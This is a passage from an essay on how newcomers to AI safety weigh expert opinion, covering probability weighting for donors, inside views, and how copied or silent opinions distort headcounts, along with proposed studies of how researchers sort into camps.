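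Garfinkel replied that thinking originally and giving reliable probabilities are different abilities. Someone who was among the first to take a theory seriously may be attached to it, or may have been early only because they didn't wait for the evidence.

Shah thought exact probabilities matter whenever somebody has to make a decision. For example, a donor might want to fund work to prevent human extinction by an engineered disease, which helps only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. Shah took Yudkowsky's probability of catastrophe from AI to be something like 99.99%, which would divide the value of the work by 10,000. Shah's own probability was below 50%, which would reduce the value by less than half.

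Ngo answered that a donor can't borrow one number from Yudkowsky and ignore the others. Yudkowsky also thinks that extra money does little to make AI safe, so his full view doesn't simply favor moving the donation to AI. Ngo preferred to give weight to a person's whole outlook. He imagined a project that is valuable only if a few of Yudkowsky's main claims are right, which Yudkowsky considers 90% likely and Ngo 10%. A donor who ignores Yudkowsky uses 0.1. A donor who halves Yudkowsky's number to correct for overconfidence, and then gives him 30% of the weight, gets

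$$0.3\times(0.9\times0.5)+0.7\times0.1=0.205.$$

The project looks about twice as valuable. Ngo thought a difference of that size would rarely change a funding decision in such an uncertain field. Shah didn't accept this way of estimating value.

Ngo's method seems better for a newcomer deciding what to read, and Shah's for a donor or anyone choosing between careers, because they have to use a number. Another commenter asked why a non-expert should correct Yudkowsky's confidence, since judging him overconfident already takes some knowledge of the subject.

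### What a newcomer can reasonably take on trust

Experienced people in the field often tell newcomers to avoid these difficulties by forming an inside view. Neel Nanda, then a researcher at Anthropic, heard this advice often during his first two years. *How I formed my own views about AI safety* (Nanda, 2022) questioned the common belief that inside views are always better and suggested combining them with expert opinion. Nanda wrote that the pressure to work everything out for himself had been "incredibly stressful" and had almost made him give up on the field. So people can withdraw because they feel forbidden to defer, as well as because they fear disagreeing with someone famous. Another newcomer titled a personal account *How I failed to form views on AI safety*.

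Nanda's shorter guide, *Concrete advice for forming inside views on AI safety*, has a section headed "Inside Views are Overrated". A set of slides, *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, explains why everyone has to defer to others to some extent. Judging when powerful AI will arrive would require understanding economics, computer chips, finance, international relations, politics and deep learning. The slides call it a caricature to say people must either follow every step from first principles or believe that AI safety matters because Yudkowsky says so.

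One researcher was less willing to give up on inside views, and couldn't immediately think of anyone who had done great independent safety research without one. They had formed their own by thinking alone for months, and by reading and talking to other students. They agreed that people without an inside view can still work on projects under a mentor who has one.

This suggests that a newcomer can defer to specialists on how fast chip production can grow, and to a mentor on which experiment to run first. Deference works badly for the cruxes between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because both are experts and they disagree. A newcomer who defers must first choose between them, probably for reasons that have little to do with the question. It would be more honest to remain unsure, or to report two separate numbers, one for the newcomer's own impression and one for a final estimate that also takes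 the experts' views into account.

Surveys could ask for both numbers as well. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), interviewers asked people working on AI safety to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring. That is a good way to collect reasons, but it can't show how much they defer when they make decisions. *Big Picture AI Safety* also cautions that the interviewees were not a representative sample, and that all of them already took the danger at least somewhat seriously.

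### Ten commenters or one

Deference also makes agreement hard to interpret. Suppose a reader sees ten comments supporting a claim, and each comment is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the ten people reached their opinions independently, the reader should multiply the odds by

$$2^{10}=1024.$$

If one person worked out the claim and the other nine repeated it, the ten comments are only as much evidence as one, and the reader should multiply the odds by 2. A reader who first gave the claim a 1% chance should then end up at about 2%, compared with about 91% if all ten people had reasoned independently. If three had reasoned independently and seven had copied them, the reader should multiply the odds by 8.

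The comments might look the same in all three cases, so it helps that the graduate student wrote their list before seeing Christiano's. If the student had only agreed with Christiano in the comments, we couldn't tell how much of the opinion was their own. The two lists still aren't fully independent, because the student and Christiano were answering the same post.

The problem is worse when people who disagree stay silent. Suppose twenty people have thought independently about a claim and are evenly divided, but eight of the ten who disagree say nothing. A newcomer sees ten comments for the claim and two against it. If the newcomer counts them as above, they look like evidence of $2^{10}/2^2=256$ to 1 for the claim, although all twenty opinions together cancel out.

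Ngo thought that the effective altruism community's move towards Yudkowsky's views over the past decade was much better evidence of Yudkowsky's judgement than Garfinkel's examples were evidence against it. The move is good evidence if people had examined the arguments, but if they moved because they respected Yudkowsky, it mostly counts his own opinion again.

Headcounts also depend on who is counted. The mentor who criticised MIRI in 2021 said that nobody except Yudkowsky and a core group there believed prosaic alignment was impossible. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky thought people would almost certainly fail at it, rather than that it was impossible. Someone else told the mentor not to rely on majorities, because 95% of machine-learning researchers didn't think alignment was a hard problem at all. Another commenter corrected that figure with a 2016 survey of people in AI, in which 39%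 called alignment an important problem and 33% thought it was harder than most other problems in the field.

### Whether the debates caused the sorting

Researchers who hold one camp's views may have got them from mentors or colleagues rather than from reading the debates. People also choose employers whose views they already share. The public arguments might therefore reflect these differences rather than cause them.

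The evidence is mixed. The three newcomers had come to believe they needed advanced mathematics, and their mentor talked them out of it, so in that case the mentor was working against MIRI's public influence. Fallenstein moved towards a plan like Christiano's while at MIRI, so working for one side doesn't fix a person's views. The site where people read may matter as much as the debates. One commenter thought LessWrong gave the older arguments of Yudkowsky and MIRI about a hundred times the weight they deserved, while another replied that few people anywhere had an alignment strategy to offer instead.

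A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If MIRI's staff are more pessimistic than other researchers, MIRI may have hired pessimists, or its staff may have become pessimistic after they arrived. To find out, somebody would have to ask newcomers the same questions before they read any of the debates, afterwards, and again a year into their first job. If employers mainly select people who already agree with them, the differences should exist before anyone starts work, but if colleagues persuade newcomers, opinions should move towards the employer's view after they join.

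A researcher could measure the effect of the debates by randomly assigning some newcomers to read the 2018 exchange and others to read a plain explanation of the same arguments. If debates sort people into camps, the first group's answers about takeoff speed and corrigibility should afterwards be more strongly correlated than the second group's, even though the 2018 exchange hardly mentions takeoff. Removing the names from half the copies of the exchange would test whether readers defer to either man, but only among newcomers, because people who have read much of either man's work would quickly recognise his writing.
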